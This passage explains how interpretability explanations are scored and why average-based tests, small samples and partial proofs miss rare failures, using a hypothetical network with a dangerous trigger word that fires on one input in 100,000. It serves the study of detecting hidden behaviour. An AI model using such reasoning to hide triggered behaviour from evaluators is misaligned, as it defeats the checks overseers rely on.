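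Tests of an explanation should account for what the predictor already knew, because its total score reflects both. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure only the improvement over a predictor that lacks the explanation. They applied the same idea to four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. Older language models given only a description of the behaviour named the same cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

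### Average behaviour and rare failures

Nearly all of these scores are averages, so rare failures barely affect them. Suppose a network follows a simple rule except when a certain trigger word appears, which happens in one input in 100,000. If the trigger makes the network do something dangerous, an explanation that leaves it out is seriously incomplete. But even if scrubbing away the trigger's effect raised the loss by 10 on those inputs, the average loss would rise by only 0.0001. A test on 10,000 random inputs would have less than a one in ten chance of including the trigger.

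Simulation scoring missed the error about "2001" for the same reason. Karvonen and colleagues excluded behaviour that occurred in fewer than 30% of responses, because measuring rarer behaviour reliably takes more samples. If a model does something in one response in 1,000, a batch of 30 responses has only about a 3% chance of containing it.

Choosing test cases deliberately helps catch false claims in an explanation. A tester who reads the description "the years 2000 and 2001" knows to try "2001". But if an explanation never mentions the trigger word, nobody will test that word unless they suspect it for some other reason.

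A guarantee also covers inputs that nobody has thought of, because any input not proven correct counts as a failure. But to rule out a trigger that causes a failure on one input in 100,000, a proof would have to establish an accuracy above 99.999%. The cubic proof for the Max-of-K networks reached 95.3%, which guarantees that level of average accuracy but allows thousands of times more failures than the trigger would cause.

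Redwood Research hoped that improved versions of causal scrubbing could help judge arguments about failures too rare to find by random sampling. The published version takes every replacement activation from inputs in its data set, so it can't test claims about kinds of input missing from the data set.
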